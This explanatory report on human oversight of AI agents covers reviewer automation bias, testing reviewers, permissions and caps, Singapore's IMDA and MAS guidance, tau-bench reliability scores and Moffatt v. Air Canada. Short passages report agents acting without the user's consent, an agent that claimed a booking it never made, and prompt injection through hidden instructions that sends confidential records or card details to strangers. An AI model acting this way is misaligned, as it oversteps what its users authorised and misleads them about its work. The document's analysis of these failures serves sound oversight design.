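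Having the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it was wrong about half the time. A reviewer's feeling that she checked carefully is therefore poor evidence that she did.

Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. It compared notes from doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes from doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. But this comparison can't show whether the doctors would have caught a wrong assessment.

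### Why a better system can have a worse reviewer

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job. He randomly gave each recruiter a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which kind they had. The applications used data from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematical ability, so he could score the recruiters' choices against a known answer.

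Recruiters with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than recruiters with the weaker AI, spent less time on each application, and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically. Those with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect, since they could improve on weak advice but also overruled perfect advice.

Dell'Acqua's model explains why effort falls. A recruiter can accept the recommendation without effort or check it carefully, which takes effort *C* and always finds the right answer. If a right decision is worth 1 to her, she checks only when the chance that the recommendation is wrong exceeds *C*.

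Suppose *C* is 0.1. If each recommendation has a 12% chance of being wrong, she checks them all and no errors remain. If the AI improves and the chance falls to 8%, she stops checking, and 8% of the decisions are wrong. More decisions are now wrong even though the AI has improved and she has behaved sensibly given how much a mistake matters to her.

Reviewers miss some errors, so the model doesn't mean that firms should buy bad software. If a system is wrong 12% of the time and its reviewer misses 10% of those errors, the remaining error rate is 1.2%. A system that is wrong 1% of the time does better with no reviewer. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, asks whether results might be better when the human isn't paying attention. They would have been with Dell'Acqua's perfect AI, because every change that a recruiter made to its advice was a mistake.

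The hospital could run into the same problem. Suppose its agent improves and gets 0.5% of dates wrong instead of 2%, but the clerks respond by checking less carefully and miss 80% of the errors instead of 20%. Undetected errors would still affect 0.4% of all dates. Patients would be no safer, even though the hospital had paid for a better agent and was still paying the clerks.

Attention is harder to sustain when there is a lot to review. If a clerk spends 30 seconds checking each booking and the agent gets 2% wrong, she comes across an error about every 25 minutes. If the agent gets 0.02% wrong, she checks bookings for about 42 hours between errors, which is more than a working week.

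Managers also have a reason to hurry her. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an executive at the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. The easiest way to cut that cost is to spend less time on each case, and nobody sees the effect on *m* unless the bank measures it.

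One remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. Tencent's coding assistant, one of the cases in IMDA's framework for agents, can read files without approval but needs permission to edit them or run commands. It also explains complicated commands and any side effects in plain language, so the engineer knows what she is approving.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm (Green, 2022). He says people can't reliably provide the oversight these rules require, so the rules give governments a false sense of security about adopting flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the results.

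Suppose a benefits office is considering software that wrongly refuses 10% of eligible claimants. The office would probably reject the software if nobody reviewed its decisions, but may consider the problem solved if an official has to approve each one. If the official catches only a fifth of the mistakes, the office will still wrongly refuse 8% of eligible claimants, while being able to say that a person made every decision.

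An experiment by Green and Yiling Chen supports his doubts about reviewers. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, participants read the files of defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case before it could adopt the system.

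Organisations can design better oversight and test whether it works. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, although the plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9. The light gives physicians a second source of information, but it could still show green for a wrong recommendation if all the models make the same mistake.

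*Trusting the Tool* describes two further findings about design. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation makes them rely on it less. Explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but they reduce overreliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. A link to the cited judgment is therefore probably more useful to a lawyer than a fluent paragraph about why the case matters.

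Incentives help too, though perhaps not enough. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that Shaw and Nave's participants overruled wrong advice far more often when they earned money for accuracy and got immediate feedback. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a different experiment, in which the model was usually wrong. Paying for accuracy there raised it only from 9% to 16%, while people without AI got 27% right. Feedback may explain the difference between the two results, but a clerk who approves a wrong appointment may not hear about it for weeks.

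Green's proposal already requires evidence that oversight works, so a successful trial would satisfy part of it. Without that evidence, Green would keep the system out of use, while under most grids it would go in the middle and get a reviewer. His rule is safer for severe harms, because an untested reviewer may miss most of them, but it would be excessive for restaurant bookings. His demand for public approval concerns the legitimacy of government decisions, which accuracy tests cannot establish.

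### Tools made for experts to use

Better checks may not be enough if the tool gives the reviewer too little to work with. In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), the economist David Autor and the Google executive James Manyika distinguish automation tools from collaboration tools. A dishwasher replaces somebody's work, while a stethoscope is useless without a person who knows how to use it. They argue that when a tool designed to automate a whole task fails to do so, it also works poorly as a collaboration tool.

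CheXpert, an AI tool that reads medical scans, was more accurate than two-thirds of the radiologists in an experiment, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists often overruled confident predictions and followed uncertain ones. The tool also lacked the patients' histories, and radiologists who disagreed with it could only choose between its answer and their own.

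Autor and Manyika use Air France Flight 447 as an example of a person taking over too late. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots, who had little recent practice in flying by hand, faced many warnings at once and stalled an aircraft they could have saved. Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the head-up display, which shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight while she flies. If the display fails during a landing, her hands are already on the controls.

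The hospital could apply this by having its agent highlight the passage about urgency in the referral and list the free slots, leaving the clerk to choose one instead of approving a finished appointment. She would then have to read the passage to choose a slot. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so it makes most sense for referrals where a wrong date could do serious harm.

Designs like this have some experimental support. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) ran two field experiments in which an AI system interviewed applicants and gave recruiters a report. Applicants shortlisted with this information passed the final human interview 17.5 to 20 percentage points more often than those shortlisted from résumés alone. The reports gave recruiters new information, whereas a score based on the résumé only reassesses what they can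 already read. However, the estimates are imprecise, and two of the researchers work at the company that supplies the interviews.

In the 2026 meta-analysis, combinations of people and AI also did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Autor and Manyika, who note that nobody wants to help an elevator find the right floor, don't claim that collaboration is always better.

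### Testing the reviewers

The most direct way to test a reviewer is to plant errors and count how many she catches. The physician trials did this, and the hospital could do the same by slipping 100 wrong dates into the clerks' queue over a few months. It would need a block to stop missed ones from reaching patients. If the clerks catch 60, the estimate of *m* is 40%, with a plausible range of about 30 to 50%.

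The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, and the hospital should score the dangerous ones separately. A clerk who catches every appointment booked for a Sunday may still miss an urgent referral booked as routine. Planting errors also affects the measurement, because clerks pay more attention when they expect tests. The hospital can use this effect by planting errors permanently, which gives clerks something to find even when the agent rarely fails. If the hospital stops planting them, the old estimate of *m* no longer applies.

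IMDA recommends tracking figures that an organisation can collect from its normal records, such as response times and the override rate (how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes). A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything without looking, and short response times may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's, but if most reviewers have stopped checking, the outlier may be someone who still checks.

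An override rate alone can't show whether review works, because it depends on three quantities:

**Override rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f**

Here *p* is the agent's error rate, as before, and *f* is the share of correct results the reviewer rejects. Very different situations can produce the same rate:

| | Agent's error rate | Errors caught | Correct bookings rejected | Override rate | Wrong dates left per 10,000 |
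|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful clerk | 2% | 80% | 0% | 1.6% | 40 |
| Careless clerk with a worse agent | 8% | 20% | 0% | 1.6% | 640 |
| Clerk who rejects at random | 2% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 197 |

A falling rate is just as ambiguous, since the clerk may have stopped looking or the agent may have improved. To tell these apart, the hospital needs to plant errors or have a second person check a random sample of the approved and rejected bookings without knowing what the clerk decided.

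Response times have a similar weakness. If nobody can read a referral in under 15 seconds, an approval after three seconds shows that the clerk didn't read it, but an approval after two minutes doesn't prove that she did, because she may have been on the phone. Dell'Acqua recorded which parts of each application the recruiters opened, and a hospital could likewise log whether the clerk opened the referral. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) compares workers' initial choices with their final answers after they saw the AI's suggestion, which shows when the suggestion led them to correct a mistake and when it led them to abandon a right answer.

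Once the hospital has measured *m*, it can redo its earlier choice. If clerks catch only 60% of wrong dates instead of the assumed 80%, approval is worth paying for only when the loss from a wrong date exceeds about $238, up from about $158. Given the uncertainty in the test, that threshold could be anywhere from $190 to $317. The loss for suspected cancer is still far above it, so those bookings should keep their reviewer. For an appointment where a wrong date costs $200, the hospital should now have someone supervise the agent instead, unless it can make the clerks' checks more effective.

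## Lowering the risk with permissions, limits and regular re-scoring

The hospital can also make wrong dates less harmful before it decides who should check them. Suppose its booking system refuses any date later than the deadline on the doctor's referral form. The agent can still pick a wrong date, but not one past the deadline. If this rule cuts the average loss from a wrong date from $300 to $100, supervision becomes cheaper than approval, even with clerks who catch only 60% of errors. The cost of checking 10,000 bookings a month falls from $10,000 to $500. The system has to take the deadline directly from the form, because an agent that mistook "urgent" for "routine" would also get the deadline wrong.

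### Five ways to limit an agent

| Limit | What it mainly lowers | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Severity, because the agent can't change or delete anything | The agent leaks what it reads, or misleads the person who acts on its findings |
| Spending cap | Severity, because each payment can lose only so much | Many small payments add up |
| Undo period before an action takes effect | Likelihood, because somebody can cancel a mistake | Nobody looks in time |
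| Sandbox, a closed environment separate from live systems | Severity, because mistakes stay inside | Somebody moves faulty work into live use |
| Approval for irreversible actions | Likelihood, because a person can stop a mistake | The person misses it |

A spending cap has to cover the total as well as each payment. If the law firm's booking agent can pay deposits of up to $50 each, a loop that makes 400 bookings could cost $20,000. A daily cap of $300 would prevent that, but it wouldn't limit the other commitments the agent can make. Tables booked without a deposit may still carry cancellation fees, and IMDA warns that an action can be hard to reverse if it creates an obligation such as a contract or a sale.

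An undo period helps only if somebody checks the action before the period ends. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a system for tracking AI agents in financial institutions, which includes a five-point scale of autonomy. An agent scores 1 if people approve every action and 2 if people can intervene but the action goes ahead after a timeout. Although these scores are only one point apart, an agent that scores 2 can have much less human oversight. If the hospital delays each booking by 12 hours, a booking made on Friday evening takes effect on Saturday morning, before any clerk has seen it. The hospital could count only working hours, but an urgent patient would then wait longer for a date.

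IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. It also suggests approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Besides approving or rejecting, the reviewer could edit the agent's plan before the agent starts. For a high-risk action, she could be required to write down the reasons for her decision.

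Approval depends on the reviewer's attention, whereas read-only access, caps and sandboxes work when nobody is watching. An organisation should therefore try these restrictions first if the agent can do its job within them.

### What an agent can do and how freely it decides

IMDA separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. Autonomy is how freely it decides what to do towards its goal. IMDA illustrates the difference with a software engineering agent:

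| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees lists of files but needs approval to open one; can't change files or use the web | Browses the web and changes files, with approval at each step or by following a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to find a fault; can't change files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes and tests code, and puts it into live use independently |

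Suppose the hospital's reminder system is texting patients the wrong appointment times, and the hospital asks this agent to help. If the agent has a small action-space and little autonomy, it might find a file called "time zones" and have to ask an engineer for permission to open it. It can do very little harm, but the engineer may spend as long answering its requests as she would have spent finding the fault herself.

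If the agent has more autonomy but still can't change anything, it reads all the files and reports that the system ignored the change to summer time. The engineer then writes the repair. A wrong diagnosis wastes her afternoon or leads her to break something that worked. The agent may also read patients' details, so the hospital should keep those out of the files the agent can search.

If the agent has a large action-space but little autonomy, it writes the repair and the engineer approves each change. A bad repair could now reach every patient, and her review is the main protection. If the agent has a lot of autonomy as well, it installs the repair itself, and thousands of patients could get wrong times before anyone notices.

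Broadly, a larger action-space raises severity and more autonomy raises likelihood. If finding the fault takes longer than fixing it, the hospital can get much of the benefit of automation from the read-only agent that works freely. The distinction between action-space and autonomy is less useful for an agent that operates a computer through its screen and browser. IMDA notes that such an agent can do anything a person could do there, so its list of tools has only one item and is little help in judging the harm it could do.

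Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, uses AI agents to read tax submissions, company reports and similar documents, then draft a memo on where a customer's wealth came from. The agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and people check the findings and make the final decision. The agents can't accept a customer, but a tired reviewer could still do so if the memo omits a suspicious payment.

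### One score for each action

Dayos set autonomy by type of ticket. The Security Autonomy Matrix, a template for computer security teams, sets it for each kind of action within a piece of work. For example, an agent that removes fraudulent emails can safely read every mailbox, but it may permanently delete a legitimate message by mistake. The template therefore sets autonomy separately for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. Its five levels range from work done entirely by people to an AI system that acts alone and is audited afterwards.

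Each row also names the person who answers for the agent, the gate where someone can approve, override or reverse an action, the risk that remains, and the events that reopen the decision. The row has an expiry date too. The hospital's row might look like this:

| Column | Entry for the booking agent |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Reads referrals and calendars alone; books routine check-ups under supervision; needs approval for urgent referrals and all cancellations |
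| Accountable person | The manager of outpatient bookings |
| Gate | A clerk approves urgent bookings and cancellations before they take effect |
| Residual risk | A doctor's office marks an urgent referral as routine; a nurse checks a weekly sample |
| Re-evaluation trigger | A new model, a new permission or a delayed cancer examination; expires after six months |

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a week, of which 9,000 are reads, 900 are routine bookings and 100 are urgent bookings or cancellations. If the hospital gave the whole job the score of its most dangerous action, clerks would have to approve all 10,000. At 30 seconds each, that would take about 83 hours. Approving only the 100 dangerous ones would take 50 minutes, which would give the clerks time to read the referrals properly.

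But separate scores can hide dangerous combinations of permissions. Reading patients' records may be safe if the agent can't send anything, and sending emails may be safe if it can't read anything private. With both permissions, it can send a patient's diagnosis to a stranger. IMDA suggests mapping how untrusted data can move through all the connected steps. A team could then give any dangerous path its own row.

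The table has no effect until somebody enforces it in the agent's settings. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and recording it in a central list. As a rule of thumb, a person shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. The expiry date ends the agent's authority unless somebody renews it, so an agent that everyone has forgotten doesn't keep its permissions. The table also gives investigators a name and a date to work from, but no study has yet shown that teams using one have fewer accidents.

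### When a limit doesn't hold

Permissions reduce severity only if the agent can't get around them. IMDA therefore prefers access controls that block a tool over prompts that tell the agent not to use it. It applied this advice to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through chat apps, which launched with few security controls. Approval rules written into a prompt may be bypassed or "forgotten", so IMDA recommends enforcing them in the surrounding system where possible. Before using the agent, an organisation should test the restrictions by trying forbidden actions.

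Even a well-enforced permission can allow harm. An attacker could hide instructions in a document that tell an agent to send confidential records to an outside address. If the agent has permission to read the records and send emails, the access controls won't block this.

Even a small chance that a limit will fail can matter a great deal if the limit prevents a large loss. Suppose a faulty purchasing agent could spend $200,000, but a cap holds the loss to $300. If the cap fails in one fault in 1,000, the average loss per fault is about $500 instead of $300, and the cap's rare failures account for 40% of that average. The team should record both figures, $300 with the cap and $200,000 without it, and test the cap as thoroughly as a possible $200,000 loss warrants. It also needs a separate way to take the agent offline.

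MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, confines agents built into suppliers' software to those suppliers' own platforms by default. Suppliers test their agents on their own systems but may not have tested them acting across several. MSD also sorts agents into five levels of agency and is building software to enforce its policies while agents run. It won't enable the higher levels until that software is in place, though this doesn't prove that the software will work.

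### From summarising to rejecting

An agent can also gain authority without breaking any limit, as people change its settings over time. An opinion article in Chief Talent Officer describes how this happens in hiring. A tool starts by summarising résumés and later ranks them. Recruiters have too many to read, so somebody sets a cutoff that shows them only the top quarter. Then somebody connects the cutoff to automatic rejection emails.

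If 600 people apply, the tool now rejects 450 of them. The manager reads the other 150 applications, interviews eight people and makes an offer. The company can still say that a person made the hiring decision, but no person decided to reject those 450 applicants. The tool gained much more authority when it went from ranking applicants to rejecting them, and no one approved the change as an increase in authority.

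The usual checks on reviewers would miss the problem. The manager could read all 150 résumés carefully and overrule the tool often without seeing any good applicants among the 450 it rejected. The company would need to read a random sample of the rejected résumés. If it read 60 and found nobody worth interviewing, up to about 5% of the 450, or roughly 22 people, could still be good applicants.

Chief Talent Officer cites a 2022 survey by SHRM, an American association for HR professionals, in which 64% said their automated tools filtered out unqualified applicants. Among organisations using such tools, 19% said the tools had overlooked or excluded qualified people. The true figure may be higher, because employers seldom learn about good applicants they never saw. But recruiters who read applications themselves also overlook people, and these figures don't show whether the tools do worse.

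The article proposes recording the most influence AI may have on each decision, on a scale of assisting, informing, recommending and determining. It argues that a system should not automatically get more authority when it improves. Under the expected-loss formula, a lower error rate is a reason to reduce review, but somebody has to measure the new rate and approve the change. If adding a rejection email requires the same sign-off as buying a new tool, the company will at least notice that it is giving the system more authority.

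### When to score a task again

An expiry date catches slow changes like these, but some events should reopen the decision at once:

| Event | Why the old score may be wrong |
|---|---|
| New model or version | The earlier trials tested a different system |
| New tool, permission or instruction | The agent can make errors that nobody scored |
| Incident or near miss | The error rate may be higher than estimated, or a limit may have failed |
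| Change in volume | Errors add up differently, and reviewers may have less time |
| Failure in a connected agent | Its mistakes may pass into this agent's work |

If the hospital's bookings rise from 10,000 to 40,000 a month, an agent that gets 2% wrong will make 800 errors a month instead of 200. The same clerks will have a quarter of the time to check each booking, so they will probably miss a larger share of the errors.

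A supplier may install a new model version without telling the hospital. Narayanan and Nagaraj would have software check for new versions automatically and suspend an agent's permission to run until it has passed its tests again. An agent would also lose that permission if its reasoning drifted too far from an approved pattern or if an agent it relied on failed. In their simulation of 17 agents, one agent's failure blocked the six that depended on it and left the other ten running. Their rules guarantee that result, so the simulation can't show whether blocking those six would prevent any harm. Blocking agents also interrupts their work, so a hospital needs clerks who can take over the bookings.

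Alarms also need careful tuning. In the same simulation, a drift alarm set in a common way flagged about 90% of the high-risk agents that were behaving normally. Staff who see that many false alarms will soon ignore them.

The hospital can set its own conditions before anyone is under pressure to relax them. For example, it might move routine check-ups from approval to supervision after 3,000 trial bookings without a serious error, which by the rule of three would put the serious error rate below about one in a thousand. It could return to approval after a single serious error, or if a monthly check of 1,000 bookings finds more than 30 wrong dates. An agent with a 2% error rate would exceed 30 by chance in only about 1% of months. If its error rate doubled to 4%, a single check would detect the change about 94% of the time.

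Withdrawing autonomy should be quicker than granting it. A clerk can resume approving bookings the same day, while the evidence for trusting the agent again may take months to collect. If the model changes, the hospital has to start a new count of 3,000.

### What Singapore expects of its banks

Banks in Singapore will soon have to show the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, that they keep records and scores of this kind. In a draft, MAS (2025) proposed assessing each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it. The final guidelines, published on 7 October 2026, cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI.

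The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that risk assessments should consider how much autonomy a system has and what happens if it performs poorly. Institutions must also keep an inventory that includes each system's approved uses and the people accountable for it. Basic rules, such as a ban on entering clients' information, are enough for proofreading emails or summarising internal meetings. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stricter controls because they affect customers so much.

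A bank remains accountable for AI that another company built or runs. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, a bank that can't bring the risk of such a service within its limits should consider restricting, suspending or replacing it. The board and senior management must oversee the risks, but they don't have to create a special AI committee.

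Under Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the requirements for oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those for controls over a system's whole life apply from 7 October 2028. A bank has a year to list and score its AI, and another to put the full set of controls in place. This order is sensible, but a bank that already lets agents make payments would be unwise to wait two years before testing the limits it places on those agents.

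The regulator has also published a more specific proposal for agents, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) explains that SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. No action goes ahead until the agent has declared it and the system has authorised and assessed it. This applies risk scoring to each action once its details are known, so a $40 payment to a regular supplier can be treated differently from a $40,000 payment to a new account.

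A-Team Insight reports that firms have tested the approach on compliance reviews, drafts for clients and routine payments within set limits. SAFR isn't regulatory guidance, and Fintech News Singapore reports that the regulator hasn't committed to making it mandatory. The regulator plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance banks need for AI agents.

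## Booking tools and the case for full automation

A restaurant booking needs far fewer safeguards than a bank's payments. Suppose the law firm's agent has to book a table for four at one o'clock on Thursday. Scoring the task starts with what could go wrong:

| Error | Cost | Who notices | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date or time | A little annoyance | The host, when the lunch appears in her calendar | Change it online or by phone |
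| Table for two | A squeeze or a wait | The host, if she reads the restaurant's confirmation | The same |
| Wrong branch of a chain | A late lunch | Often nobody until the guests arrive | A taxi |
| Two tables | An empty table for the restaurant | The restaurant, perhaps only at lunchtime | Cancel one in time |
| No table, although the agent reports one | Four people with nowhere to eat | Nobody until the guests arrive | Another restaurant |

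All five errors have low severity, so the task belongs in the bottom row of the grid however often they happen. The restaurant also sends its confirmation to the person who cares most about the lunch, which gives the firm a free check. A paid reviewer would add little and, on the firm's earlier figures, already costs more than she saves. The host could approve each booking herself, but checking the date, time and branch would take her nearly as long as booking the table.

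The missing booking is the hardest to catch, because people seldom notice when an email doesn't arrive. In an example from *T1-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, a small model called GPT-5.4-nano found the right flight, asked whether to book it, and confirmed the booking once the customer agreed, but never used the booking tool. A second AI model graded the conversation five out of five. The firm can guard against this by adding a lunch to the calendar only when the restaurant's system has returned a booking number.

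### Google Duplex and the people behind it

At its 2018 developer conference, Google demonstrated Duplex, software that could book a table by phone. Duplex said "umm" and "ah" like a human caller. After complaints that this tricked people, Google confirmed that the system would identify itself, according to Thubron's *A quarter of Google Duplex calls are made by humans*.

A year later, Google told the New York Times that about 25% of Duplex calls started with a person in a call centre and that 15% needed a person to step in, according to Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019). If the 15% refers to calls that the software started, Duplex completed about 64% of all calls alone. In the newspaper's tests, people completed three of the four successful bookings. If Google's figures are right, people would complete at least three of four by chance about one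 time in seven.

Some of the handovers were deliberate. Android Authority (2019) describes checks on whether the name on the reservation sounded like a prank, whether the phone number was foreign and whether the restaurant was in a hotel. If something looked wrong, the system passed the task to a person. This division of work is sensible because people handled difficult cases instead of approving easy ones. But it makes the product's success rate a poor guide to how well the software works alone. A firm buying a booking service should ask how many bookings people complete, because the error rate may change if the supplier removes those people.

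### What booking agents do in 2026

Newer agents work directly in booking systems as well as over the phone. In the 2026 tests, they ask for missing details, search, propose an option and usually wait for approval before changing anything. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a results page from a company that routes requests to AI models, describes a successful run by GPT-5.1. The agent found the right flight reservation among several and confirmed the changes and payment method with the customer. It then added three bags, replaced the passenger and upgraded the fare.

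Agents sometimes do more than the customer agreed to. *τ-knowledge*, from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, reports that many models carry out the right actions and then add "helpful" extras without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

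A booking service could keep an agent from skipping the confirmation by blocking the charge on its payment page until the customer presses a button that the agent can't press.

### Measuring whether an agent succeeds every time

The best-known tests of this kind of work belong to the τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench") family. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays a customer with instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a rulebook and tools for looking up and changing orders or reservations. A program then compares the final database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information. An agent fails if it only claims to have made a required change, but it can still pass if it breaks the shop's rules by returning an item without the customer's consent.

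An average success rate doesn't show whether a customer with the same request would get the same result tomorrow. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at a task. If it succeeded in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is:

**pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)**

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from the *c* successes, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n* trials. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. For an agent that succeeds in six of eight trials, pass^1 is 75%, pass^2 is 54% and pass^4 is 21%. A measure with a similar name, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. It suits a programmer who can test several answers and keep the one that works, but not a diner who wants only one table.

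Two agents can have the same average success rate and very different values of pass^k. Suppose one always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while another has an 80% chance of succeeding on each attempt at any task. The first has a pass^8 of 80% and the second about 17%. The first is much easier to use safely, because the firm can find out which bookings it gets wrong and give those to a person.

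In the original results, GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, completed 61% of the shop tasks on average. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8, the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, would have been about 2%. The measured value was a little under 25%, so some requests were evidently much safer to automate than others.

Scores have risen a lot since then. The table adds OpenRouter's airline results, Sierra's banking results, Sierra's *τ-voice*, which covers customer service by voice, and AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail*. The last of these collects scores that others have published, so its figure is less certain.

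| Tasks | Best model listed | Average success (pass^1) | Success on every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 2024 | GPT-4o | 35% | – |
| Airline, November 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 80% | – |
| Online shop, 2024 | GPT-4o | 61% | Under 25% (pass^8) |
| Online shop, August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | – |
| Customer service by voice, April 2026 | A Grok voice model | 67% | – |
| Banking, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37% | 21% (pass^4) |

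The failure rate of one in five on airline tasks doesn't necessarily apply to booking lunch, which usually takes one search and one change. The airline tasks involve baggage rules, gift cards and several changes at once, and Yao and colleagues found that tasks requiring more changes to the database were harder. The banking tasks are even less like booking lunch, since each requires information from 18.6 documents on average.

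The scoring is also sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. OpenRouter notes that an agent fails if it reports savings of "$23,552.50" when the checker requires "23553". On tasks where the right response is to refuse, an agent that does nothing will pass. Some of the original 50 airline tasks were also wrong or impossible, and a Princeton results page, *Benchmark*, keeps only 26 of them. The best agent on that page completes 83% of the 26, so bad tasks probably don't account for most of the failures.

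The same agent's confidence gives little warning of its mistakes. Given one success and one failure, its confidence was higher for the success only 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. An agent that asked for confirmation only when its confidence was low would let many errors through, so it's better to require confirmation for particular actions, such as buying a ticket. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that consistency and other aspects of reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

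Bookings are harder to automate at restaurants that take them only by phone. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* tested voice agents on calls with accents, background noise and bad connections, and found that mishearing one letter of a name or confirmation code could ruin the rest of the call. The best voice score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, so any figure for phone bookings will soon be out of date. The firm could still let the agent make these calls, as long as the restaurant sends a written confirmation.

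### Changing the task until the answer changes

A wrong non-refundable ticket costs $360, well above the $143 at which the firm's $2 check starts to pay for itself. The check would prevent an average loss of about $5. The traveller should approve the flight just before payment, checking the name, date and airports in the airline's own system rather than in the agent's summary. If she can cancel free for 24 hours, the agent can book alone and she can check the ticket that evening.

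**A medical appointment.** Here the hospital's answer still applies: someone supervises the agent for routine check-ups, and a clerk approves each urgent referral.

An agent can pay a small deposit under the firm's daily cap without approval, but a transfer to a new account should need approval. Success rates from booking tests don't help the firm set the cap, because an agent that books the right table may still pay the wrong person.

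Suppose 1,000 diners each have an agent that holds tables at three restaurants and cancels two of them an hour before dinner. The restaurants lose 2,000 reservations. If a quarter of those tables stay empty and each would have brought in $80, the loss is $40,000. Requiring human approval wouldn't prevent this, because the diners would approve all three bookings and don't bear the loss. The company running the agents has to score the harm to restaurants as a group and limit each diner to one table per meal. With that limit in place, the agents can keep booking without approval.

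A malicious web page listing restaurants could contain hidden instructions for the agent to send the diner's card details to a stranger. Ordinary trials can't show how often this will happen, because it depends on how many attackers try and how good they are. Rabanser and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks from their measurements. The diner may also miss the problem if she is only asked to approve a table. It's safer to keep the card details away from the agent and let it use only a fixed list of booking sites. An attacker could then still get the agent to book a bad restaurant, but the task would be back in the low-severity row.

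### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An automated booking service can also do harm before anyone books, by giving a customer wrong information. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, addresses who pays for such an error by a chatbot on the airline's website.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to the airline's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page that said the airline wouldn't consider requests made after travel.

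Moffatt also phoned the airline, where an employee estimated the reduced fare at about $380 each way (all sums are in Canadian dollars). There is no evidence that the employee mentioned claiming the discount afterwards. Moffatt then bought two one-way tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for it on 17 November. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund.

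Air Canada argued that it couldn't be held liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or the chatbot.

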